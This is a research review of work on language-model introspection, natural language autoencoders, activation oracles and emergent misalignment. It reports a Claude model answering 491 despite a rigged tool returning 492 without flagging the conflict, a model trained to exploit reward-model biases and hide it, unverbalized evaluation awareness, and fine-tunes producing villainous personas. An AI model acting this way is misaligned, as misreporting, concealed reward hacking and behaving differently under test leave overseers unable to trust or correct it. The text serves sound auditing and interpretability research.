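Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, used 500 concepts to study how Gemma 3 27B detects a concept injected into its activations. Soon after the layer where the concept is injected, they found features that respond to unusual activity along many different directions. These features suppress "gate" features in later layers. Without that suppression, the gate features make the model answer "no" when asked whether it detects an injected concept. The model relies on largely separate parts of its later layers to name the concept.

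The version of Gemma that had not yet been trained as an assistant could not detect injections. It reported one in about 40% of trials with an injection and 42% of trials without. In OLMo 3.1 32B, whose developers publish the intermediate versions, the ability appeared when training began to use pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

Gemma also failed to report some injections it could detect. Ablating the direction for refusals raised the detection rate from 10.8% to 63.8%, perhaps because assistant training teaches models to deny having thoughts. The false alarm rate rose from 0% to 7.3%, which the researchers call modest. If half of all cases contain an injection, 90% of the alarms are correct (63.8 / (63.8 + 7.3)). If only one case in 100 does, 8% are. A developer relying on a model to report rare internal faults would be much closer to the second case. The ablated model also detected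 the injection and named the concept in only 24.1% of trials.

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) argue that models can detect that something is unusual but can't identify what it is. They repeated Lindsey's experiment with 821 concepts on Qwen3 235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Depending on the layer, Qwen reported an injection in 4–54% of usable replies but named the right concept in only 1–14%. If Qwen could partly read the injected concept, its wrong guesses should resemble that concept, for example "cake" for "bread", but 74.8% of its 4,733 wrong guesses were "apple". Lederman and Mahowald think the correct guesses come from the injection itself, which makes the model more likely to write the word whether or not it has recognised anything.

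Another of their experiments supports this view. They put the concept word into the model's own earlier reply as a plain-text clue. In Qwen this raised correct naming by up to 17.7 points and detection by up to 11.4, and in both models naming improved more than detection at every layer. Naming and detection can therefore change separately, which agrees with what Macar and colleagues found inside Gemma.

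Steering also makes some models more inclined to say yes. At one setting where Qwen detected injections well, it claimed in 29% of trials to feel as though it had hands. It reported injections more often than that, so the tendency to say yes can't explain all of those reports. In a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, the same tendency does explain the yes/no answers. Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026) found in *Detecting the Disturbance* that one strong injection moved the answer towards yes by 3.19 logits when they asked about an injected thought, and by 3.22 when they asked questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment.

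Yet the same small model could identify which of ten sentences contained the injection with up to 88% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing. A general tendency to answer yes would not help with this task. The model could do this only for injections in early layers, which later layers have more chance to process.

### Whether this counts as introspection

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) argues that Lindsey's experiment does not necessarily show introspection. The model might detect only that something about its situation is abnormal, and report an injection because the prompt suggested one.

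Singh and colleagues tested this by adding trials that left the activations unchanged and used the prompt to tell the model that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Gemma 3 27B, which could detect real injections, often reported an injection in these trials too. The models could only choose between an injection and nothing unusual, so this mistake is not serious by itself. But when "the text was manipulated" was added as a third option, Llama performed close to chance and mostly chose "injection", while Gemma preferred "nothing". Neither model could reliably distinguish a change to its activations from a strange instruction in its prompt.

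Singh and colleagues also re-examined experiments in which models learn to predict labels derived from their own activations. Simple classifiers that saw only the embeddings of the input words did about as well as the models. When Singh and colleagues replaced the labels with ones unrelated to the text's meaning, the models' accuracy fell almost to chance. The models had probably been classifying the input text, which did not require them to monitor their own activations.

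They also argue that no behavioural test can show whether a model introspects. Everything a language model does is a computation on its activations, including judging whether a film review is positive, and nobody calls judging a review introspection. They use the word only for a separate process that monitors such a computation, and think that only evidence about the mechanism could establish that this process exists. They see the circuit in Gemma as a step towards that evidence, but think it might still be an ordinary anomaly detector.

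Developers need to know whether a fault comes from the prompt or from the model, however introspection is defined. The models in the three-option test were bad at telling these apart. Claude Opus 4.1 might do better, but outside researchers cannot inject concepts into it to check.

A model's reports about its own state can also depend on the wording of the prompt. In *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, Szeider (2026) gave four models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, an impossible task and had them rate their distress from 1 to 7 with every action. One tool was described as restoring the system to a neutral state but did nothing. After using it, the models rated their distress 1.17 points lower on average, although they were no closer to finishing. A tool with a neutral description had a smaller effect. Szeider notes that the ratings might faithfully track some internal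 state that the description changed, as a placebo can change how a patient feels. Either way, a developer would be wrong to read the lower ratings as a sign of progress.

### Training models to explain themselves faithfully

If ordinary training does not reward faithful explanations, another kind of training might. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) inserted a word or phrase into a question and checked whether the model's answer changed. For example, they changed "Jordan stayed late at the office to finish a colleague's report" to "Jordan secretly stayed late", which might change how the model interprets Jordan's motive. During training, they rewarded explanations that mentioned the insertion if it had changed the answer, or omitted it if it had not.

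Their measure is the correlation between influence and mention. With invented numbers, 100 questions might turn out like this:

| | Explanation mentions the insertion | Explanation leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion changed the answer | 30 | 10 |
| Insertion did not change the answer | 10 | 50 |

The correlation is (30×50 − 10×10) / √(40×60×40×60) = 0.58. A planted-hint test uses only the top row, where this model scores 75%. A model that mentioned every insertion would score 100% on that row, but Cheah and colleagues count its correlation as 0.

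Training raised the correlation from near zero to as much as 0.664 in two models with 8 billion weights, and to 0.691 on a set of questions kept out of training. Learning to report one type of insertion helped little with other types. Models that had learned to report random words mostly did not learn to report a user's stated opinion, and the reverse failed as well. A developer would therefore need to know which influences to train on.

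Another of their results suggests that knowing about an influence and reporting it are separate skills. They trained models to answer yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed the answer. The correlation between these predictions and the truth rose above 0.66, but the same models still left the insertions out of their explanations.

Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, asked whether trained explanations describe the model as it is or as it was. They trained Qwen3 8B to say how its answer would change without a hint, using examples that described its behaviour before training. Because training also changes behaviour, some of these examples went out of date. To limit this, they minimised

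loss = error on the explanations + λ × drift from the original model's answers

With λ = 1, some drift remained. When the old and new behaviour needed different explanations, the model described its new behaviour 79% of the time, even though every training example described its old behaviour. The figure was 82% for moral judgements of users' stories and 63% for refusals. With λ = 0, the explanations fitted the old behaviour better.

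Guo and colleagues then patched activations at many places and measured the effect on both the answer and the explanation. The two effects correlated at 0.89, compared with 0.53 for the model trained with λ = 0. Some correlation is expected because the answer and the explanation depend on the same question. The difference between the two models is therefore better evidence than the 0.89 alone that the first model uses some of the same activations to produce its answers and its explanations.

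### Accurate reports and grounded reports

A model's report about itself can be accurate without depending on what it describes. For example, a model that says it is a transformer is right, but it probably learned this from its training data. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) call a report *grounded* if it arises from the process it describes. They trained models in which accuracy and grounding can be studied together.

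The researchers made up 100 characters with hidden preferences, such as caring a lot about the noise of a washing machine and little about its price. They trained Qwen3 32B only on examples of the characters' choices, never on statements of their preferences. They then worked out from the model's choices how much weight it gave each attribute, and compared these weights with the ones it reported when asked. Early in training, its choices already fitted the intended preferences well (a correlation of 0.82), but its reports fitted its choices poorly (0.25). Later, these correlations rose to 0.92 and 0.83, so the reports had become accurate even though the researchers had not trained the model to make them.

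Atkinson and colleagues next trained 32 pairs of models, each on one new character. Half started from the early version and gave inaccurate reports, and half started from the later version and gave accurate ones. For each model, they estimated which parts mattered for choosing and which mattered for reporting. The average similarity between these two sets of estimates was 0.34 in the accurate models and 0.08 in the inaccurate ones. In the accurate models, both tasks relied most on layer 38 of 64. In the inaccurate models, reporting also relied most on layer 38, but choosing relied most on layer 49, whose output comes too late for layer 38 to use when the model describes its preferences. In a smaller model, limiting training to the earlier layers made the reports more accurate.

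This is a promising way to check reports that nobody can verify from behaviour, but the evidence so far is narrow. All 32 accurate models share one starting point and all 32 inaccurate ones share another, so some other difference between the starting points could contribute to the gap in similarity. The preferences were also simple weights that the researchers had put there themselves.

### What a behavioural measure leaves open

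The measures of Cheah and Guo and their colleagues both judge whether an explanation is faithful by what happens when someone changes the input. Researchers can apply this kind of test to thousands of examples, but it can't establish how the model reached its answer. For example, the school method of addition and Haiku's two paths give the same sums as long as both methods work, so changing the numbers and checking the answers would not show which method Haiku used.

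Such measures can mark a true explanation as false. In the earlier example of the model that gives in to an insistent professor, removing the credentials does not change the answer, so the test counts them as having no influence. If the model's explanation includes the user's being a professor as part of the reason it gave in, the model loses the reward, even though the route that responds to credentials was active. Training on this measure would teach the model to leave the credentials out of its explanation.

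A model's answer can also change for trivial reasons. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that models sometimes answer differently when a comma is removed, or when they are run again on the same input. So when inserting a word changes the answer, the word's meaning may not be the cause. Repeating each question and inserting other words of similar length would show how often answers change for such trivial reasons.

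### Using a stated reason to choose a repair

A developer can safely test an unfaithful explanation, even though Herrewijnen and colleagues hold that nobody can safely act on one. If a model says it rejected an applicant for lack of experience, the developer can change only the experience in the application, then only the name. If only the name changes the decision, the stated reason was wrong and the developer knows which examples to collect for retraining. A developer who plans to repair the model through training data or the prompt may need no further diagnosis.

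Steering, ablation and weight editing require more, because the developer has to choose a place inside the model. None of the studies above shows that a model can name the layer or direction responsible for an ordinary fault. The model's stated reason can suggest which prompts to compare in a patching experiment, but the developer still has to run the experiment to find the place. Researchers also train separate modules to describe activations in words. This avoids relying on the model's ordinary explanations, but the descriptions may also be inaccurate.

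If the model reports nothing wrong, the developer learns very little, as with a clean scan. Opus 4.1 failed in about 80% of the trials with injected concepts. Real faults are probably harder to detect, since they are part of the model's normal operation and may not stand out from it.

The developer should also test the repair by checking the model's decisions, not by asking for its reason again. Training that penalises a bad reason may change only the explanation, so the model could learn to stop mentioning the applicant's name but still reject the same people.

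## Translating activations into sentences

Somebody still has to label the features that sparse autoencoders produce, so researchers have started to train networks that describe a model's activations directly in English, without relying on the model's own account of its reasoning. The best-known tool of this kind is the natural language autoencoder, which Anthropic introduced in May 2026. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues trained one for each of three Claude models, the largest being Claude Opus 4.6 (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026).

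### How a natural language autoencoder works

An autoencoder compresses its input and then rebuilds it from the compressed form, which here is a short English text. Two copies of the model under study do the compressing and rebuilding.

1. The researchers run the model on some text and record one token's activation h at one layer, usually about two thirds of the way up the stack.

2. The first copy, the *verbaliser*, receives a fixed prompt that asks for a description, with h in place of one word's embedding. It writes a few short paragraphs, z.

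3. The second copy, the *reconstructor*, has only the layers up to the one that h came from. It reads z, without seeing h, and produces an estimate R(z) of the activation.

Training adjusts both copies to minimise

loss = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

The reconstructor learns by ordinary gradient descent and the verbaliser by reinforcement learning. The verbaliser writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes the ones with the smallest reconstruction error more likely.

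At first the verbaliser produces nonsense, because it has not been trained on inputs with an activation in place of a word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore began by training both copies on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which had read snippets of text and guessed what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each. A penalty then kept the verbaliser's writing close to the style of these summaries.

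They report the quality of the reconstruction as

fraction of variance explained = 1 − loss / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average activation. A score of 0 is no better than guessing the average every time, and 1 is perfect. Training on the summaries gave 0.3–0.4, and the finished autoencoders reached 0.6–0.8.

### Why the text does not have to be true

Suppose a model has only two activations, (1, 0) for a passage about dogs and (0, 1) for a recipe. Their average is (0.5, 0.5), and the squared distance from each activation to that average is 0.5. The table compares three verbalisers, each with the best possible reconstructor.

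| Text for the dog passage | Text for the recipe | Loss | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| "About dogs" | "About baking" | 0 | 1 |
| "About baking" | "About dogs" | 0 | 1 |
| "In English" | "In English" | 0.5 | 0 |

The second verbaliser is always wrong but gets a perfect score, because the reconstructor has learned what its false statements stand for. The third scores 0 even though it is always right. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) make the general argument that a text can contain enough information to pick out an activation and still describe it wrongly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also say that nothing in the objective ties the text to the activation's meaning, and they rely on the initial summaries and the penalty to make that connection.

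In *How robust are natural language autoencoders to initialization?*, Zhang and Turner (2026) tested how much the initial training summaries matter. They trained one autoencoder for Qwen 2.5 7B on normal summaries and another on summaries that Claude had deliberately filled with false statements. After full training, the two reconstructed activations almost equally well, explaining 70% and 68% of the variance, but a judge model rated 7.6% of the first one's claims as plausible and only 0.7% of the second one's. The false summaries usually still quoted the last word of the text correctly, which may have carried much of the information.

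Training removes some kinds of falsehood. When Zhang and Turner ended every summary with a statement that Carthage must be destroyed, the verbaliser dropped it within the first 100 of 780 training steps. The statement took up space and, because it never varied, didn't help reconstruct any particular activation.

### How often the descriptions are wrong

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 split descriptions into claims about the input text and check them against that text. Many claims were false, and the proportion of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. Claims about broad themes were more reliable than claims about details. Zhang and Turner report that, for Opus 4.6, 64% of claims about themes were correct, compared with 28% for named people and things and 24% for details. For a passage about Korean historical records, for instance, the verbaliser got the subject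 right but named a source that the passage didn't mention.

Claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were also more often true. Deleting a true claim from a description harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to identify individual false claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore read the descriptions for themes and trust a specific claim more if it recurs.

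Independent tests on smaller open models have been less favourable. In Zhang and Turner's normal run, the share of plausible claims fell from 21% after the summaries to 7.6% at the end of the run. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) retrained autoencoders for three models and found that confabulation increased as reconstruction improved. The input text contradicted or did not support 76–93% of the claims from the four autoencoders that Anthropic had released for open models. This count is strict, since it probably includes correct guesses about what comes next in the text.

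Yet the same descriptions were useful even when their details were wrong. A judge model that saw only a description picked the true continuation of the text from ten candidates at least 96% of the time. In one of Lek and colleagues' examples, the input gave a performer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, and the description offered several invented "real names". A reader would learn that the text reveals somebody's real name, but not what the name is.

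In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) tested how much the details matter to the reconstruction by changing 1,517 specific claims, one at a time, to false alternatives. Only about 2% of the changes made the reconstruction noticeably worse. The test is insensitive, since a related check succeeded only 28% of the time in detecting a topic known to be present. Dividing 2% by 28% gives a rough corrected figure of about 7%, which is still low. Training therefore provides little incentive to correct most details.

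In toy models whose contents Dingeto knew exactly, the verbaliser and reconstructor also developed private codes. These were false statements, like the swapped labels in the table, that the reconstructor relied on but a separately trained reconstructor could not use. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. These changes hardly affected the reconstruction, so a code based on wording or order is unlikely. But paraphrasing a false statement preserves the false claim, so the tests could miss the kind of code Dingeto found.

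Lek and colleagues propose a different training signal, because the usual one doesn't reward some true information. Suppose an activation is equally likely to be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1). The statement "it is horizontal" rules out two of the four, but the other two still average (0, 0), so the reconstructor's best guess doesn't improve and the verbaliser isn't rewarded for the statement. In their method, Flow-NLA, the reconstructor also receives a noisy copy of the activation and has to remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies between (1, 0) and (0, 1), the same statement identifies the activation as (1, 0). With this method, most claims were still unsupported or contradicted, but their share fell from 78–84% to 61–73%, with about the same usefulness.

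All these measurements concern claims about the input, which anyone can check against the text. For a diagnosis, an engineer needs claims about the model's thinking, for example that it suspects a trick, and there is no ground truth to check those against. It is unclear whether the rules of thumb apply to them. Neighbouring tokens often have similar activations, so a verbaliser that misreads one may misread the next in the same way, and the repeated error would then look reliable.

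### The calculator that returned 492

In one test before the release of Opus 4.6, a user asked the model to solve an arithmetic problem using a code tool. The right answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Opus answered 491 without mentioning the conflict, although it had been instructed to report the tool's results accurately.

The right repair depends on the cause. If the model had set out to deceive the user, its developers would have to work on its honesty. If it had trusted its own arithmetic instead, they could train it on examples in which tools return surprising results.

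The verbaliser's descriptions suggested that Opus had worked out 491 while reading the problem and later used this stored answer. They also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model misreported the result. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive.

They then checked this with an attribution graph, which does not use the verbaliser. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active throughout the original problem, before the tool had run. A feature for 92 was active on the tool's output. Both influenced the final answer, but the stored 91 did so more strongly. The graph therefore supports the claim about the stored answer. It does not test the claim about deception, which rests on where the word appeared. A stronger test would be to suppress the features for 91 and see whether the model then reports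 492.

The stored answer was also easy to guess. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) described the behaviour to two older Claude models, whose training data predates the work on autoencoders, and asked for possible causes. The models suggested the stored answer first in all 20 attempts. In the same test on three other published cases, including one in which an early Opus 4.6 answered English prompts in Russian, their first three suggestions included the reported cause in at least 60% of attempts. Three of the paper's four authors had also worked on the autoencoders. In these cases, the descriptions seem to have helped more with choosing between hypotheses than with finding them.

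### Testing claims about the model's thinking

Nobody can check directly what a model believes, but researchers can test whether the descriptions correspond to something that affects its behaviour. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this by editing a description and turning the edit into a steering vector:

Δ = R(edited text) − R(original text)

h′ = h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖

In one experiment, the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, while the user asked for an odd one. Opus nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in the description of a single token and added the resulting vector at that token. Opus then gave odd numbers more often than it did with a random vector. The edit included no particular answer, so it did more than make a particular word more likely.

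Šekrst and Geld point out that the vector may act like an added instruction that even numbers are penalised. The experiment would then show that this state influences the choice, but not that it is a belief. The behaviour was also fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it on the public version of Opus.

A larger set of tests concerned evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. For each transcript, the researchers generated descriptions at 50 random tokens in the model's replies and counted the transcript as showing awareness if any description referred to a test. They changed the situation in three ways.

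- They compared evaluations with ordinary use. The measure flagged 2 of 50 transcripts from Anthropic's coding tool, and more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, the model never mentioned a test in its own words.

- They steered the model towards or away from evaluation awareness, and the measure rose or fell accordingly on all six evaluations they tried.

- They had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations to be more realistic. The measure fell or stayed the same on every one, though some of the differences were within the noise.

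These results show that the verbaliser picks up something that differs between tests and ordinary use. Šekrst and Geld argue that the results don't identify what differs, because a representation of artificial prompts or exam-like formatting would change in the same way as a belief about being tested. The steering test is also partly circular, since the researchers added the vectors at every layer, including the one the verbaliser reads.

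Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measure only for comparisons. Even in comparisons, the baseline is uncertain, because 2 flagged transcripts out of 50 are compatible with a true rate of up to about 14%. In a test where the model could blackmail an engineer, the measure detected awareness less often than the model mentioned it openly, apparently because 50 tokens are a small sample of a long reply.

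### Finding a hidden objective

The best evidence that the descriptions help diagnose faults comes from a model whose fault was already known. A team that included several of the same researchers had earlier trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents about an invented Oxford study. The study listed 52 biases of reward models, the systems that score answers during training. One supposed bias was that reward models give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. Further training taught the Claude model to exploit 47 of these biases and to hide that it was doing so.

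Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave AI agents various tools and asked them to find the root cause of the model's biases. An agent succeeded if its report established that the model had learned about the biases as a documented phenomenon. Agents that had an autoencoder and could talk to the model could succeed without seeing any training data. Typically, an agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, read the autoencoder's descriptions of the activations, and found the behaviour labelled as a known reward-model bias. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. They had features for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected them.

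The set-up favoured the natural language autoencoder in some ways. The researchers trained it at a layer where earlier work had found the relevant concept, and one trained at a later layer did not mention reward models. Its verbaliser also started as a copy of the faulty model, so what it wrote about the Oxford study may have come from its own weights rather than from the activations. That makes no difference to an auditor who wants to find the fault, but it weakens the result as evidence about what the activations contain. The autoencoder also did not help the agents find significantly more of the individual biases. When the agents could search only the early training documents, they did well without it.

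*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) applied the four released autoencoders, unchanged, to twelve models that had since learned to hint at a secret word without saying it. At positions where the text was identical for every model, the descriptions named the right secret word 12–25% of the time and another model's word at most 2.8% of the time. This difference can only have come from the activations, which rules out knowledge in the verbaliser's weights as the explanation. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) also recovered the word for most such models, by describing the difference between a model's activations and those of its original version.

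### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a model trained to answer whatever question a researcher asks about an activation, such as whether the model it came from believes it is being tested. Training one takes fairly little compute. *Activation Oracles* (2025) used about a million examples, and training Qwen3 8B on them took ten hours on one H100 processor. But researchers need training questions whose answers they already know. For example, they can instruct a model to bring up quantum paradoxes, then ask the oracle what the model is going to talk about.

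Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained oracles for Opus 4.6 and found that simple rewordings of a question changed the scores by about 10%. The oracles also gave confident answers that were invented. One oracle, asked about a reply on bypassing electronic locks, answered that users choose the name "C4YOURSELF" because it is memorable. The researchers find such inventions harder to spot than a verbaliser's, because the question gives the oracle something to build a plausible answer around. For the same reason, they give more weight to an unprompted mention of Russian than to a yes to the question of whether the user is Russian. Their very simple training recipe probably made the oracles more sensitive to wording and more prone to invention.

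An oracle can also give a correct answer without using any information about the model's thinking. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an oracle may reconstruct the nearby text from the activation and infer the answer from that text, as any reader could.

In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5 27B to put the sign § in its answer whenever it took a prompt for a test, and not to mention tests in its written reasoning. This gave them something close to a ground truth. They then tested whether an oracle could predict the sign from earlier activations. The oracle's best set-up reached a median AUROC of 0.632 over four sets of prompts, compared with 0.580 for the best set-up of the same model without oracle training. The best probe (0.661) and a relative of the logit lens (0.717) scored higher,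 but none of these methods was reliable. The sign mostly appeared when prompts had exam-like wording, so it may not represent subtler suspicions, and the study did not include natural language autoencoders.

### Explaining faults that nobody planted

Hidden objectives and secret words are unusual faults because training has added a concept unrelated to the prompt, which stands out in a description. Karvonen and colleagues also tested the tools on faults that nobody had deliberately trained into the model. For example, Gemma 3 27B misread a short program in 26 of 30 attempts, answering that the function call randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 9 when it actually returns numbers from 2 to 11. When the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error occurred in only 1 of 30 attempts, so the original names had caused it.

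In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.8 judged 1,294 claims that a particular edit to a prompt would change Gemma's behaviour, working from the transcript for each. Half of the claims were true. Access to a natural language autoencoder, an activation oracle or a sparse autoencoder did not improve its judgements, and its AUROC changed by between −0.012 and +0.004 across all the settings tested. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro also did no better with the tools than without them.

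The outputs usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but not the connection between them. The autoencoder's descriptions stated that the part of the prompt caused the behaviour for only 0.6% of the true claims. An engineer who reads "parameter names" and "range of values" in a description doesn't learn from it that the names caused the mistake.

The test did not let the tools intervene on the model, because intervening would come close to running the experiment whose result Claude had to predict. A developer has no such restriction and could rename the parameters. Karvonen and colleagues therefore treat their result mainly as a warning about cases such as a model realising it is being tested without saying so, where a developer cannot check the tools' reports with a clean edit to the prompt.

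## From a diagnosis to a change in training

Renaming the parameters corrects Gemma's answer to that one prompt, but Gemma may well get the next program wrong if it uses the same names. Renaming and steering are both *run-time corrections*, which someone has to apply every time. A *learned correction* changes the model's weights, through editing or further training, so nobody has to intervene each time. A developer can switch off a run-time correction that turns out to do harm, but a learned correction stays with the model wherever it runs, including on the computers of people who download it.

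A correction made through training may still treat only a symptom. Suppose a model has learned to be rude from a complaints desk's transcripts, and its developers train it to answer general questions politely. It could then pass politeness tests and still insult customers who complain. The developers would have better evidence of a cure if the model also stayed polite on prompts that resemble the transcripts, and after further training on other subjects. The best evidence would come from training two copies of an earlier version without the fault, one with the transcripts and one without. If only the first copy becomes rude, the transcripts were the cause.

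Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes a fault that faded from the model's outputs but perhaps not from its activations. An earlier Anthropic experiment had used a fictional company, Jones Foods, and instructions to play down animal welfare. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes referred to these instructions when a prompt had the same format, although the prompt did not contain them. The final version did this much less often, even though Anthropic had made no change aimed at the problem. Yet when a tool generated descriptions of the final version's activations on the same prompt, they still mentioned Jones Foods. Anthropic concludes that the model still associates the prompt with the experiment. But it had trained the tool from an early version of the same model, so some of the mentions may have come from the tool's own weights.

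### Why early versions of Opus 4.6 answered in Russian

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied to English prompts in Russian, Spanish, Arabic or another language. In one example, the model replied in Russian to someone who wrote in English at three in the morning that they couldn't sleep and felt like dying. They were drinking vodka while their mother slept in the next room.

The model still answered in Russian when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced "vodka", the obvious possible trigger, with "champagne". The descriptions of the model's activations had mentioned Russian before "vodka" appeared, at the word "next", where a sparse autoencoder feature for Russia also became active. A little later, a description suggested that the user was writing broken English, probably translated from Russian. The researchers also examined five conversations, each with a switch to a different language.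 In all five, the descriptions mentioned the language of the reply long before the reply switched to it, and hardly mentioned other foreign languages.

This led the researchers to suspect faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the reply in the original language. A model trained on such examples would learn to look for signs of the user's "real" language and reply in it. The researchers later found training data that matched this description. They report a similar success with a model that kept writing 48 as its answer although its working kept giving 24. In that case, they had already suspected that the model had memorised problems with wrong answers.

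Neither the paper nor the system card reports that Anthropic corrected the mistranslated data, or that the language switching stopped as a result. The system card attributes the switching to "earlier versions", which suggests that it became rarer. But the Jones Foods references also became rarer without a targeted repair, so even if the switching had stopped completely, that would not show that the mistranslated examples caused it. The explanation is still a good one, because the examples contain exactly the behaviour that the model showed. Training one copy of the model with those examples and another without them would show whether they caused the switching.

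### Emergent misalignment and the "toxic persona"

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on code with deliberate security holes. When asked questions unrelated to code, the model then gave malicious answers, such as praise for Nazis and dangerous medical advice. The researchers called this *emergent misalignment*. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI got the same effect from bad advice on health, law, car maintenance and other subjects, with about 6,000 examples for each subject.

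To find out what the training had changed, they trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's middle layer. For each feature i they calculated

change = average of fᵢ after fine-tuning − average of fᵢ before

over 44 prompts that tend to bring out misaligned replies. They took the 1,000 features with the largest increases and steered with each of them. Ten stood out because they made the original model misaligned and could also make the fine-tuned models less so, with at most 10% of the replies incoherent.

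The strongest of the ten features was a "toxic persona" feature. It was active on the speech of morally dubious characters in ordinary text, and on jailbreaks that tell the model to play a role in chats. Steering towards it made GPT-4o answer like a comic-book villain. Several of the other nine features related to sarcasm. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model had learned about such characters from its original training text. A villain or a sarcastic adviser would plausibly give bad advice, so amplifying that character helps the model fit the bad examples, but also brings out the character's other habits.

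Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the analysis on four open models with 7 to 27 billion weights. They compared each misaligned model with a copy trained on good advice in the same field, so that changes due to the subject alone would cancel out. Of 126 candidate features, 25 caused misalignment. The strongest raised the share of misaligned replies in Gemma 3 27B to 62%, compared with at most 35% from the bad training. In the three models where they ran a random control, the chosen features produced an average of 2.2–4.6% misaligned replies at their best strength, compared with 0.06–0.20% for random features from the same pool.

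Steering also worked as a run-time correction. After Llama 3.1 8B was trained on bad medical advice, 22.9% of its replies were misaligned. Amplifying a feature for its role as an assistant lowered this to 1.7%. However, the features that best induced misalignment were often not the ones that best suppressed it, and models trained on bad security advice were harder to correct.

Features found in an already misaligned model might reflect the misalignment without helping to cause it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) extracted its persona directions before anyone had trained a misaligned model, then intervened on them, using matched random directions as controls. This makes it more likely that the directions help cause the misalignment.

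### A quick repair and what it left behind

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI needed surprisingly little training to correct a model they had trained on insecure code. They trained it further on good examples, in 35 steps of four examples each, without using any knowledge of its features. Secure code reduced the share of misaligned replies to 0.1%, and correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%. With longer training, the model corrected on code also wrote less insecure code than the one corrected on health advice. The researchers suggest that training on an unrelated subject may mainly suppress the broad misbehaviour and leave more of the original habit of writing insecure code.

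Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, tested this kind of repair by training GPT-4o on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 harmless examples. The model then gave almost no misaligned replies to the usual test questions. But when a system prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, a format that resembles the insecure code, the rate was 0.41%, about ten times as high. That is only about ten replies in 2,400, and they were concentrated in two of the eight questions. GPT-4o without either round of training gave none.

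The effect was far larger when the researchers tried another proposed remedy, mixing harmless and insecure examples in a single round of training. The table shows the share of misaligned replies.

| Model | Insecure code in the mix | Usual questions | With the coding prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
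| GPT-4.1 | 90% | under 2.1% | 43.3% |

In another experiment, 20% of the training examples were recipes for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were ordinary recipes without fish. The resulting model gave no misaligned replies when asked how to make a quick buck, but 4.3% of its replies were misaligned when the question specified the maritime industry.

The features may be useful as a warning. Wang and colleagues found that the toxic persona feature became more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, although the model scored 0% on their misalignment test. Dubiński and colleagues found that a model trained on 5% insecure code was misaligned when it had to answer in Python strings. The feature may therefore have detected misalignment that the usual questions missed. The two studies trained different models, so this is only a guess.

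### Whether the suspected data produces the fault

Vetter and colleagues found suspicious data and then trained models on it. They ranked a million web documents by how strongly each activated the features that caused misalignment. The top documents included descriptions of villains, stories of domination and cynical opinion pieces.

They then turned up to 1,000 of the documents for a feature into replies to invented user requests and fine-tuned a model on them. This mostly made the models incoherent. The highest rate of misaligned replies was 4.6%, in a run where 32% of the replies were incoherent. When GPT-4o mini instead wrote new questions and answers inspired by the same documents, misalignment reached 10.8%, with 5% incoherence. Questions and answers inspired by random documents had less effect. In one comparison on Gemma 3, they led to 4.0% misaligned replies, against 10.4% for the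 selected documents.

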